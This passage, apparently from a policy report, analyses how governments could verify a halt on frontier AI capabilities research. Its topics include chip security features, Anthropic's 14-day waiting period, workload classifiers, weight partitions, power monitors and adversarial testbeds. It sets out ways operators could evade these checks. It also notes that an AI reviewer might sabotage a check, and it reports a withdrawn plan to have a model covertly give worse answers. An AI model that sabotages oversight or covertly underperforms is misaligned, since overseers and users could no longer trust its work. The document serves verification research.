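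As in Shavit's scheme, random inspections would soon find tampering that affected 1% of a company's chips, but they would probably miss tampering that affected only eight. To catch small experiments, the seal therefore needs to trigger an automatic response, such as erasing the chip's signing key. The chip would then stop sending valid signatures, and the verifier would notice without a visit.

An automatic response could also be triggered by accident, such as when a technician drops a server. If the response blows the chip's fuses, the operator loses an expensive accelerator. Erasing the key does less harm, because the maker could inspect the chip and issue a new key.

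### Backdoors, abuse and lost sales

Critics worry that any mechanism for controlling a chip from outside gives attackers a way in. The risk differs greatly among the five features. A meter, a location check or a signed report doesn't let anyone stop the chip, though a fault in the added software could still expose data. With licences, someone who stole the signing key could authorise forbidden work, and someone who blocked renewals could shut down a service. Petrie and colleagues propose open-source designs for the security processor, so that outside experts could look for weaknesses. This would help against hidden backdoors but wouldn't protect the regulator's signing key.

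A government could also abuse the power to switch off a company's chips. It might delay licences for a firm that had criticised it, or use chips sold abroad as leverage over another country. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement and rates the idea as politically speculative. One remedy is to require signatures from several independent bodies, like the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. But nobody has built such a system, and its designers would have to decide whether the chips keep running when a signatory doesn't respond. Stopping them would let any signatory shut down the service by doing nothing, while letting them run might leave a halt order with no effect.

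For a domestic halt, it is simpler to leave out the remote off switch. A government that can obtain a court order and send officers to a data centre gains little from being able to stop chips remotely. Reliable reports are much more useful to it and less dangerous to build. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even reporting could become a tool of surveillance, so the law would need to limit what the chips report and who may see it.

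Chip makers also have commercial objections. Foreign buyers may avoid American chips that report to Washington, and every new circuit adds cost and delay. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that of course they could track the chips, according to an MIT Technology Review story summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already work on H100s.

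These replies are convincing for location checks, and Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence strengthens them. They don't show that meters or licences would be cheap or reliable. Even for location, Nvidia would not say whether its software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

O'Gara and colleagues think trustworthy chips might even increase sales, because a government that could see how foreign buyers used them would have less reason to restrict exports. They concede that the government might need extremely high confidence before it lifted existing controls. Under a domestic halt, a chip maker could limit the damage to its foreign sales by activating the features only on chips registered to developers that the law covers. Exported chips would still contain the dormant circuits, however, and foreign buyers would have to trust that nobody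 could turn them on.

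## Research done by running models: Anthropic's 14-day waiting period as a test

Most of the checks described so far work better for detecting training than for assessing inference, but a halt also has to cover the research that AI agents do through inference. In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a rule that restricts such research for a short time after it trains a major model. The rule is real and narrow, so it is a good test of what a verifier could confirm from hardware.

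### The rule and who would check it

Dario Amodei announced the waiting period on 30 November. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that safety and security work can still use the new model during that time. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait. He proposed that a law start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially.

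The rule matters because AI already speeds up this research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). In Lifland's model, described in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), making every incremental improvement wait 60–90 days from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. Both delays are medians with wide uncertainty.

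Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, since waiting that long for each of six successive models would give the world only 84 more days. A short wait also limits what a company gains by cheating, though two weeks still has some value in a race where, as Amodei wrote, leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

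The two versions of the rule don't cover the same work. Amodei's proposed law would bar a new model from being "used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models", whatever the purpose of the work. If the new model wrote a million worked solutions that the company later used to train a successor, that would plainly enhance the successor, but the company could argue that producing training data is not research.

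Both versions also need a definition of when training ends. A developer saves copies of a model throughout training, and a copy from the last week may be nearly as capable as the finished one. Read literally, Anthropic's rule applies only after training ends, so researchers could use that copy before then. Anthropic may not intend this, but a law would have to prohibit it.

News reports on the waiting period mention no test specific to it. The obvious people to check compliance are embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that they can observe models during training, speak directly to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. It also acknowledges that no standards exist for what information they should see. Anthropic's *An update on independent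 evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team such access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Both announcements came before the waiting period, so they do not explain how evaluators would check compliance with it.

An evaluator could ask researchers which model they used last week and read a sample of the agents' logs. This is more direct than any chip measurement, but a few evaluators cannot follow thousands of agents working day and night. A monthly compute ledger would close after the 14-day wait had ended, so it could help prove a breach but not stop one. The developer would have to keep the agents' logs long enough for someone to examine them.

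### Three jobs that look alike to a meter

Consider three agents that all use the new model five days after training ends.

| | Customer's coding agent | Internal capabilities agent | Internal safety agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Speed up a retailer's search program | Find a change to the optimiser that lets models learn more from the same data | Find out which training examples taught a model to deceive its testers |
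| Weights and chips | New model on H100s | The same | The same |
| Computation | Reads text and code, then generates tokens | The same | The same |
| Tools | Edits code and runs tests | Edits training code and starts small training runs | Edits training code and starts small training runs |
| During the 14 days | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

The chips do the same arithmetic for each token, whether it is part of a shopping website or a training algorithm. A power probe can distinguish reading a prompt from generating an answer, but all three agents do both. The proportions vary more from task to task than between customers and researchers.

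A chip may also serve all three agents at once. Inference servers combine requests into batches to avoid reading the weights from memory separately for each user. A single forward pass could therefore produce a next token for each of the retailer, the optimiser project and the safety study. The chip's power draw, temperature and memory use would then reflect the whole batch, so even perfectly accurate readings could not be attributed to one of the three agents.

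Compute totals don't help much either, because agents need little compute. Suppose 1,000 research agents each generate 50 tokens a second, around the clock, with a model of 100 billion weights. At 2 FLOP per weight for each token, they need

1,000 × 50 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

An H100 performs fewer operations per second when generating text than when training. If each one sustains 4 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, a tenth of the training speed used in earlier examples, the 1,000 agents would occupy 250 chips, or 0.25% of a cluster of 100,000. An operator whose ledger left 2% of the cluster unexplained could hide about 8,000 such agents. It would hardly need to hide them, though, because it could log them as safety research.

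Research agents leave another trace when they test their ideas, because the tests usually involve training. A verifier could look for these tests under a halt that forbids all capabilities experiments. The waiting period still allows tests designed by people or older models and forbids only the new model's help. A meter's readings of the training run would be the same whichever model proposed it.

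### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is training, but chips may spend most of their time on its inference stage, in which the model generates attempts at a task. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight and learning from it takes about 6, so generation accounts for a quarter of the operations if every attempt goes into an update. It takes up a much larger share of the chips' time because chips generate text more slowly than they train. Developers may also discard attempts the model would learn little from, such as those on a task it always solves, which raises generation's share further. The table assumes, as above, that chips generate text at a tenth of the speed at which they train.

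| Share of attempts used in updates | Generation's share of operations | Generation's share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 77% |
| One in four | 57% | 93% |

In the second case, a job on 1,000 chips could have about 930 that only generate attempts and 70 that update the weights. A probe on a randomly chosen chip would have a 93% chance of recording only inference.

Changes in the weights are a better clue. When a model learns from its own attempts, the chips generating those attempts have to reload the updated weights periodically. If the verifier receives a trustworthy hash of the weights on each server, the hash would change with each reload and reveal the training.

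The hash of a model's weights would not change if its outputs were used to train a different model. Anthropic's new model could spend its first two weeks producing solutions, scores and explanations to train its successor, and every server would still report the same approved weights.

Safety testing and the first half of reinforcement learning can both involve running a model on the same task thousands of times and scoring the attempts. The text might look unusual, but it may not show which of the two is happening, because they can be the same computation until someone uses the scores to update a model. To tell them apart, the verifier would have to follow the attempts and scores after they leave the server and establish whether they enter a training set.

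### Small experiments, and ideas that work only at scale

The more developers can learn from small experiments, the more a verifier loses by missing them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is the source of the estimate mentioned earlier that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

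The same estimate implies that the other half needed more. Scher also cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that several of the most consequential innovations are compute-dependent, meaning their benefit differs between small and large training runs. A test on eight chips could make such an idea look useless when it would help a large model, or promising when it would not. A developer that relied only on hidden small tests would therefore choose badly, at least among innovations of this kind.

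Larger tests are easier to find, but only very large ones are easy. The table assumes a cluster of 100,000 H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and an operator that wants a result within 14 days. The last column gives the number of randomly chosen chips the verifier must inspect during the test to have a 95% chance of finding it, assuming that inspecting a chip running the forbidden job always reveals it.

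| Size of the test | Chips needed for 14 days | Share of the cluster | Inspections needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 2 | 0.002% | 78,000 |
| 10²² FLOP | 21 | 0.02% | 13,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 207 | 0.2% | 1,400 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,070 | 2% | 140 |

A test a hundred times larger than Barnett's typical small innovation would still occupy only 0.2% of the cluster, so a ledger or facility meter would probably miss it. Random inspections of single chips could find it, but inspectors would have to do 1,400 of them in two weeks, which is a lot of work. The number of inspections would be manageable for a test that used 10²⁴ FLOP.

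Hardware measurements are therefore still somewhat useful even if they miss the small experiments. But Barnett's estimate and the finding on scale both describe past research, so they may not hold for research by AI agents. If agents become good at predicting from small tests how an idea will perform in a large model, developers will need fewer of the large tests that hardware measurements can detect.

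### Checks that read the work itself

Because the three agents differ in what they are working on, a verifier has to look at prompts, code, data or the identity of the model. Scher lists several ways to do this, most of them automated so that people see only suspicious cases.

**Classifiers on prompts and outputs.** A separate program reads the prompts, tool use and answers of every inference job and flags those that look like restricted research. Many AI companies already screen for prohibited uses such as weapons development. Scher expects that it would be easy to add AI research to the list but hard to prove to outside inspectors that the screening covers everything. Inference needs few chips, so a small unmonitored cluster could undo much of the benefit. Users or agents might also disguise their work, for example by splitting a research problem into routine programming tasks.

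Anthropic has already tried something like this on its customers. It planned to quietly give worse answers from Claude Fable 5 to prompts that appeared to target the development of frontier language models, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Critics feared that this would stop academics from testing the model or doing AI research in the public interest. Goldman (2026) reported on 10 June that Anthropic had withdrawn the covert policy. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic would instead visibly redirect flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and give API users a reason.

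This episode is evidence that a developer can put such a screen on a commercial service, but not that the screen would catch the developer's own researchers, who know how it works and could ask colleagues to adjust it. A government verifier would need to control the classifier or regularly test it with disguised research requests.

False alarms are another difficulty. In Cankaya's example of a fleet that answers 17 billion requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 17 million false alarms. Screening only the company's own accounts is more practical. If internal agents completed 10,000 tasks a day, the same rate would produce ten false alarms, which a small team could investigate. Limiting the screening this way would also avoid the method's main privacy problem, which is that it reads customers' conversations. But it would miss a researcher who used a customer's account.

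Even a classifier that always identified a task's subject correctly might not be able to determine its purpose. Suppose an internal agent is assigned to find out why a model ignores instructions late in long conversations, and then to change the model's training to fix the fault. That could be safety work, because it makes the model easier to control, but it would also make the model more useful for long tasks.

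In **AI-assisted code review**, an AI system examines a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents. It might report only that a particular file contains a new training algorithm, so inspectors wouldn't have to see the file. Companies already use AI reviewers to look for bugs, and Scher thinks some of these tools could be adapted. The verifier would have to confirm that the review happens every time and that nobody can trick the reviewer, and be confident that the reviewer is competent and does not sabotage the check. Customers would lose little privacy, but the developer would have to expose its most valuable code to the reviewing system.

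Code review suits a halt on capabilities research better than it suits the waiting period. A new optimiser in the code is a likely breach of a halt, but it breaches the waiting period only if the new model helped to write it, which reviewers can't determine from the code alone. The developer would have to attach a record to every change, stating which person or model made it and linking to the agent's log. If an employee copied the new model's suggestion by hand, no record would link the change to the model.

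In a review of training runs, the developer submits the code for all its runs, or for those above a certain size, and reviewers check whether any algorithm is both new and relevant to frontier AI. This can work even if the verifier misses the original research. Small experiments have limited value until their results are used at scale, so staff who secretly develop a better algorithm on a few chips will eventually want to use it in a large run, where the review could find it.

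It has two weaknesses for a halt at one developer. First, reviewers need a reliable list of the methods the company already had, preferably recorded on the day the halt begins. Second, the secret work might not appear in any training run until the halt is over, when using it may be legal. The second weakness is severe for the waiting period, because the company could start using its discoveries on day 15. The loss of privacy again falls mainly on the developer, whose newest methods are trade secrets. Automated review would reduce that loss.

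Reviewers can also examine training data. A rule might limit how much AI-generated text the data contains or specify which models may produce it. That would address the case where a new model writes solutions for its successor to train on. However, Scher thinks that methods for proving which data a model was trained on are not ready for use, and that improvements to data are hard to define.

With a **list of approved models**, the verifier allows chips to run only certain models. Under a general halt, the list should contain only models that can't do restricted research, but nobody can currently establish with confidence that a model can't. Developers can filter research skills out of the training data, train a model to refuse such work or test whether it can do it, but Scher notes that all of these methods have robustness problems. An earlier form of technical enforcement, digital rights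 management (the copy protection on films and software), has a poor track record.

The waiting period makes the list much simpler. The verifier needs only the hashes of the permitted older models and the date when the new one may join them, and doesn't have to judge what the new model can do. The list must name permitted models, because changing a single weight gives a model a new hash and would get it past a list of banned ones. Chips would have to use attestation to report which models they are running, with the gaps described in the previous section. This would reveal little private information, since the verifier sees only hashes.

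### An illustration with three partitions

A developer could implement most of the waiting period as a rule about where the model's weights are kept. The arrangement below is an illustration, not a description of Anthropic's practice. However, according to Parekh, Anthropic already keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters, so some of the necessary infrastructure may exist.

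Suppose the developer divides its 100,000 H100s into three partitions.

| Partition | Chips | Models allowed during the 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 80,000 | New and older models |
| Safety | 5,000 | New and older models |
| Research | 15,000 | Older models only |

Storage systems in the research partition hold no copy of the new weights, and a network barrier prevents anyone from transferring one there. The barrier also stops programs in the partition from sending prompts to the new model. Every inference server reports the hash of its weights, and an inspector compares the reports with the approved list. The rule covers every version saved during the new model's training run, to prevent the use of nearly finished copies.

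If the reports are genuine and complete, the verifier can establish that no chip in the research partition ran the new model during the 14 days. This means the company's researchers could not use the new model through their normal tools. To break the rule, an operator would have to misuse another partition, leave some chips out of the inventory or tamper with the reports.

The arrangement leaves several ways to do forbidden research with the new model. In the simplest, a researcher at home or a friendly outside company could use a customer account to ask the model to improve a training method, then send the answer back to the research team. The customer partition would report the correct weights, and the ledger would show a paying customer. The recorded traffic would contain the research prompts, but someone would have to suspect the account and read them. The developer could check who its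 large customers are and forbid staff to use outside accounts, which would make the scheme riskier but not impossible.

A developer that doesn't need to release the model at once can remove the customer loophole by keeping the model out of the customer partition until day 15. The developer would lose some revenue, but only the safety partition would need monitoring during the 14 days. Holding the model back from customers would be much harder with a 90-day wait.

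The safety partition is a bigger problem than its size suggests. At the earlier rate of four agents per chip, its 5,000 chips could run 20,000 agents. If 5% of them worked on capabilities, that would be 1,000 agents working continuously for two weeks. Inspectors could read a random sample of the agents' tasks. If 5% of tasks were forbidden, reading 59 would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided that nobody had tampered with the sample and the inspectors could recognise forbidden work. If 0.1% were forbidden, they would have to read about 3,000 for the same chance. The AI Futures Project's idea of compulsory publication would also discourage misuse.

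Results can also move between partitions. A useful change to an optimiser may take only a few lines of code, so limiting the amount of data that leaves the safety partition would not stop it from getting out. The developer could hold all files from that partition until day 15, but this would also delay urgent safety fixes, and staff could still remember an idea and type it in elsewhere. Strictly separating the safety and research teams would help, but it would hinder both teams' work, because safety researchers often need to know how the next model is being built.

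### Purpose or measurable facts

The partition works because a machine can report whether any research chip loaded the model's weights before 15 December. Determining whether anyone used the model for capabilities research would require someone to read the work and judge its purpose. A rule about chips is easier to enforce than one about purpose, but it covers a different set of activities.

| Rule stated by purpose | A measurable substitute | What the substitute gets wrong |
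|---|---|---|
| No capabilities research with the new model for 14 days | No research chip may run any copy of it for 14 days | Misses research through customer and safety accounts |
| No experiments on better training methods | No training above 10²¹ FLOP outside an approved list | Misses about half of past innovations, if Barnett's estimate applies, and delays large safety experiments |
| No use of the new model to improve its successor | No text from the new model may enter any training set for 14 days | Blocks some maintenance fine-tuning and misses advice given to researchers |

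Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a similar choice that Amodei has considered for broader limits on the pace of AI. A government could limit the computing power available for AI research and development, or block the training and deployment of models that lack matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Lifland favours computing limits and expects disputes if officials have to judge which models are safe enough.

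A computing limit helps verification because chips and hours can be counted. But someone still has to decide which hours were research, and the hardware helps little with that decision, as the example of the three agents shows. The operator could relabel research as customer or safety work, so verifying the limit requires either reading the work or checking a simple external fact, such as a payment from an unrelated customer. A rule based on safeguards depends less on sorting jobs and more on expert judgement about the model.

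A halt law could combine a measurable rule with a broader ban on using the model for capabilities research. The measurable rule would apply every day, and hardware reports could quickly show whether a research server had loaded a model it was not allowed to run. The broader ban would cover deliberate attempts to evade that rule, such as buying access through a friendly company. Prosecutors would then have to prove purpose only in cases where evidence from staff, messages or agents' logs had already given them reason to investigate.

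## Combining the checks at one developer's data centres

A verifier at a real developer would run several of these checks at once, because each misses something that another can catch. Two reports from July 2025, both about treaties between states, consider what a whole system of checks could achieve.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues sort the main verification mechanisms into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar mechanisms that, if fully built, could confirm compliance on its own.

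| Layer | What it adds at one developer | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed reports of the software and weights on each chip | A design flaw that no software update can fix |
| Network taps | A record of what went in and out, for re-running and reading | Work that sends out almost nothing, or encrypted traffic to which the verifier has no key |
| Power and other physical sensors, with re-runs | A total for all the work done, to compare with the declared work | Jobs smaller than the measurement error |
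| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know what a job was for | Few people know, and all of them are loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between different people's accounts | People who lie well, or who were never told |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the operator's cooperation | Secrecy, and legal limits on spying at home |

For a domestic halt, subpoenas and search warrants would largely replace the intelligence layer.

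The layers that rely on people can reveal what a job is for, which no instrument measures. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially read some of their employer's declarations and meet the verifier regularly in person. An engineer who spent a week testing a new optimiser on 512 chips would notice if the log listed those chips as serving customers.

Staff who might reveal a violation also make the technical layers harder to defeat. A company that wanted to forge its chips' reports would need people to find a weakness and tamper with the machines, and any of them could talk. This protection is weaker against smaller violations, which need fewer people. Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models and OpenAI listed 287 to GPT-4, but a handful of people could run a small experiment, and AI agents could reduce that number further. Baker and colleagues mention training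 AI systems that do engineering work to refuse forbidden tasks and report them. Someone could remove that training, but that person would be another potential witness.

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but at one developer several of them could fail together. The chip reports, taps and sensors all depend on a complete inventory, because none of them covers a chip that the verifier doesn't know about. Taps and sensors both rely on trusted computers to re-run declared jobs, so someone who compromised those computers could weaken both. Whistleblowing and interviews both fail if only a few loyal people know about the violation.

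A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose three checks each catch 60% of undeclared jobs and fail independently. All three miss a job only 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the time. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the job ran on chips missing from the inventory that all three use. The chance of missing it rises to

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.064 ≈ 16%,

and adding more checks that use the same inventory could never bring it below 10%. Money for a fourth instrument might therefore do more good if the verifier spent it on counting chips.

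### The Oxford report

Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware alone. They judge that rules about computations in data centres, the category that includes a halt, could not be verified if implemented today but could be after five years of serious effort. Their proposed scheme needs simple, single-purpose verification devices in the data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust to analyse secret data.

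The report makes four pessimistic assumptions so that its conclusions will hold up if conditions get worse:

- Developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

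The "Yes" also assumes, more optimistically, that governments will pay for the equipment and let others install it. A domestic halt avoids much of that difficulty, because the government can order the installation and has less need to protect military secrets from the verifier. The assumptions about small sites and better algorithms still apply, and they are directly relevant to small experiments. The rating covers only whether a verifier can check rules about computations, not whether anyone can write such a rule for "capabilities research".

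Harack and colleagues reach much the same conclusion as Baker and colleagues, but the two reports share an author, Miles Brundage, and draw on much of the same research. Neither group tested a complete system.

### From 11,000 alarms an hour to a number people can handle

In the single-GPU test described earlier, Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would produce

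100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 false alarms an hour.

If each took an inspector an hour to investigate, the verifier would need 11,000 inspectors on duty day and night.

The figure is only illustrative, because it comes from one chip, one small model and a single alarm. Even if every chip behaves like the one tested, a standard 95% interval for the cluster runs from about 300 to 63,000 alarms an hour. The alarms would also be correlated. If an engineer updated the serving software, thousands of chips might depart from their reference at once, and one explanation would account for all those alarms. Correlation doesn't change the average number of alarms, but it can greatly reduce the number of separate investigations.

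Changing the monitor's settings won't solve the problem by itself. Kimpson tried a range of thresholds and several rules for how many flagged windows should trigger an alarm. Every version found all 188 hidden episodes, and none raised more than four false alarms during idle time or two during serving. The detection results are reassuring, but 8.8 hours is too short to show whether a stricter rule could cut false alarms a thousandfold.

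**Switching off idle chips** might prevent many false alarms. Kimpson's one false alarm came while the chip was idle. Under a halt, the operator could cut the power to chips it didn't need, and any current they drew would then be suspicious.

**Pooling signals** from neighbouring chips would help more. Suppose each false alarm lasts 30 seconds, chips raise them independently, and the verifier responds only when at least three of the eight GPUs in a server are in alarm at once. The 12,500 servers in the cluster would then produce about five false alarms a day. The real number would be higher, because chips in one server share software and their false alarms would tend to coincide. The operator could also stay below the threshold by hiding work on only one chip in each server, but those chips would have to exchange gradients over the network, where taps could record the traffic.

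The verifier could also pool readings from different instruments. The facility-level tracker of Kimpson and colleagues is set to allow a false alarm in 1% of its five-minute windows, which comes to about 170 a day with 60 switchboard meters, as at Meta's site. The 1% is based on simulated power data, so a verifier would have to reset the threshold using real recordings known to contain no training, or artificial recordings generated from the live signal.

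If the verifier acted only when a meter and a probe both raised an alarm, an operator would need to fool only one of them. It would be safer to use agreement between instruments to decide which alarms to investigate first.

**Longer observation** has few drawbacks under a halt. Kimpson's monitor typically reacted within seconds, but even a small experiment can occupy its chips for days. A verifier could therefore ignore brief alarms and add up each chip's time in alarm over a day, which would also detect training done in short bursts. The facility tracker's method of combining a day's evidence kept the chance of a false alarm at about 0.1% however long it ran. If the same method worked on single chips, which nobody has tested, it would wrongly flag about 100 of the 100,000 chips over the whole halt.

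**Re-computation** can then clear many of the remaining alarms without an inspector. If a trusted computer re-runs one minute of the declared work around each alarm, even 11,000 alarms an hour would require only about 190 chips, or 0.2% of the cluster. A match doesn't rule out hidden training alongside the declared job, so the verifier must also check how long the job took. Some re-runs should cover randomly chosen chips that raised no alarm, because a monitor with a bad reference can miss hidden training.

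### What follows an unresolved alarm

Baker and colleagues describe increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous evidence between states. At a single developer, they might work like this:

1. **Clarification.** The operator has a short deadline to explain the alarm, for instance by producing the record of a software update.
2. **Focused investigation.** The verifier re-runs more of the work from the suspect server, attaches extra probes and interviews whoever scheduled the job.
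3. **More intrusive access.** Inspectors read the job's code and the agents' logs, which they would normally leave to automated tests.
4. **A pause.** The operator stops the suspect machines while the investigation continues.
5. **Penalties.** If doubts remain, the government may impose a partial penalty, so that a company can't profit from a series of small violations that are each too ambiguous to prove.

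Baker and colleagues reserve pauses for extreme cases because they are considering pauses of whole clusters. At the $2 an hour they assume for an H100, leaving a cluster of 100,000 idle costs $4.8 million a day and also harms customers. Leaving one eight-chip server idle costs less than $400 a day. A domestic verifier could therefore isolate one server early, before anyone could erase the evidence, then copy its memory and switch it off.

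### What could be ready, and when

| Start of use | Mechanisms | Costs in published sources |
|---|---|---|
| Next month | Inspectors on site, a physical count of chips, scheduler and billing records, interviews, whistleblower reports, telemetry from independent cloud companies | No total estimate; mostly staff |
| After a year of installation | Sealed meters on power feeds, probes on a sample of chips, taps at the edge of the building, a small trusted cluster for re-runs | Taps: under 0.01% of the data centre's cost. A year of stored traffic: about €22.5 million. A rack of current AI servers: over $3 million |
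| After a new chip generation | Trustworthy on-chip meters, expiring licences, secure processors built in beside the chip | Replacing 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each: $3 billion |

The checks available next month depend more on access than on technology. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could count chips and set up cameras immediately, and that physical access can often substitute for immature devices. The Institute for Progress thinks the threat of legal action alone may make domestic enforcement feasible today. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside staff could make it extremely difficult to hide unapproved training runs. That seems right for training successor models, but checks on small experiments and on research done by agents would depend almost entirely on staff and the developer's own logs.

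The most doubtful part of the schedule is how much could be ready after a year. Each device exists or resembles one that does, but nobody has run them together on a commercial service. Cankaya's network recorder is still a simulation, and a government would have to order hardware before the pilot projects had produced results. Power meters are the safest choice because they need no access to data. Taps and re-runs might cover one part of a cluster within the year, which should be the part where the developer runs its own agents.

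Published estimates of how long new hardware would take differ widely. Scher and Thiergart allow two to five years for FlexHEG processors, and think engineers would need less than two years to design and test one version that could be added to existing chips. Ansari estimates 5.5 to 8 years for on-chip metering, including the time for new chips to spread. Scher and Thiergart made their estimates in November 2024, have low confidence in most of them, and assume political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Without that urgency, their figures are probably too short.

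### The Lucid testbed

Before relying on a combined system, a government would want skilled people to try to defeat it. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an early attempt at this. The startup is fitting verification equipment to two servers, with 16 H100s in total, at a government-funded research institute whose cluster continues its normal work. It wants to verify claims about where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded.

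A small controller in each server starts before the main processor, checks the firmware and signs the power readings. Other devices limit and measure network traffic, and the processors and GPUs attest to which software and model they are running. A separate computer compares all this with a signed list of declared jobs and issues a receipt. Each receipt is linked to the one before, so nobody can remove one unnoticed.

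The host institute plans the attacks without showing Lucid Computing the plan in advance. The project's targets include detecting chips moved without permission and estimating computation from power use to within 10%. Meeting these targets would be good progress for a prototype, but as with the ledger, a 10% error would leave room for thousands of small experiments.

The design also discards the traffic after measuring it. This protects customers, but an inspector could not later read what a research agent was doing. Lucid Computing plans to add re-computation during the 18-month project. It acknowledges that nobody knows how to scale the system from two servers to 100,000 accelerators, and that the system can't cover undeclared chips.

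Lucid Computing reports that a review of the field by Amodo rated the security of re-run servers, the installation of taps, and physical security and audits as "not on track". The review also found that attempts to defeat re-computation systems had not begun. In its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, Lucid Computing offers researchers free use of a second site in Sunnyvale, California, to test power, network and physical checks. The site has one cabinet so far and no guaranteed GPUs.

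### A proposed US programme

The Institute for Progress proposed a much larger effort in August 2026. It estimates that barely 50 people work on AI verification worldwide, and wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would coordinate four projects:

- **Shared testbeds.** Companies would donate hardware on which researchers could build and break prototypes. A good cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars.
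- **Small prizes.** Philanthropists would pay for solutions to well-defined problems, such as cheaper cryptographic proofs. An earlier competition paid out over $4 million and made related proofs 2 to 11 times faster on average, depending on the category, and up to 150 times in one. The zkLLM proofs described earlier took nearly 2,000 times as long as the original computation, so even a 150-fold gain would leave them about 13 times slower.
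- **An adversarial contest.** Teams would run real AI jobs on small clusters under mock agreements. They would win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated.
- **A fully verifiable data centre.** The partners would combine the surviving components in one building and measure the cost of running advanced models there.

The contest is the most useful part for verifying a halt, because it would measure how often the checks catch people with a strong reason to cheat. The Institute warns that one possible contest rule, allowing reinforcement learning only if it aims to make models safer, may be impossible to verify even in principle. A halt that lets safety work continue has the same problem.

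These projects are recommendations, and the plan includes no committed funding for them. The Institute also wants Congress to give the centre at least $84 million a year, and it wants the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation to start verification programmes. The foundation has allocated $1.5 billion over ten years to a scheme for independent research organisations. That money could fund verification work but isn't reserved for it. Lucid Computing's European testbed already has a government-funded host and attack team. Amodo's pilot is also under way. Private funders granted $4.1 million for FlexHEG research in 2024.

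### Trade secrets and stolen weights

The main objection to a combined system is that it would make theft easier. Verification equipment adds devices, keys and people to buildings that hold some of the world's most valuable software. The Institute for Progress concedes that some mechanisms would give outside attackers, insiders and the AI models in the building more to exploit. It recommends building its verifiable data centre separately from one designed for maximum security.

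The risk of exposing confidential information varies greatly among the instruments. A power meter outside the servers never handles weights or text, although its readings could reveal when a company trains its models. Network taps are more dangerous because they need readable traffic. Storing that traffic would also conflict with the promises some developers make to business customers not to keep their data. A halt law would have to override those promises or exempt the customers, and an operator could use an exemption to hide research.

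Amodo and Lucid Computing both favour "structured transparency", in which the parties agree in advance which information may leave the data centre. Baker and colleagues add physical safeguards. The operator could inspect the verifier's devices, take apart a random sample of them, keep them offline and monitor everything that leaves the room where the re-runs happen.

Limiting the output protects weights very well. The 200 GB model in the earlier examples is 1.6 × 10¹² bits. If the sealed room released 10,000 yes-or-no verdicts a month and a thief controlled them all, copying the model would take about 13 million years. If each verdict carried a kilobyte instead of one bit, it would still take more than 1,600 years.

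Research ideas are much harder to protect. The description of a new training method might fit in a few kilobytes, and no output limit can stop an inspector who reads the code from remembering the method. The government would have to vet its inspectors, restrict them from working for competitors and punish leaks, as it could with other officials who handle commercial secrets.

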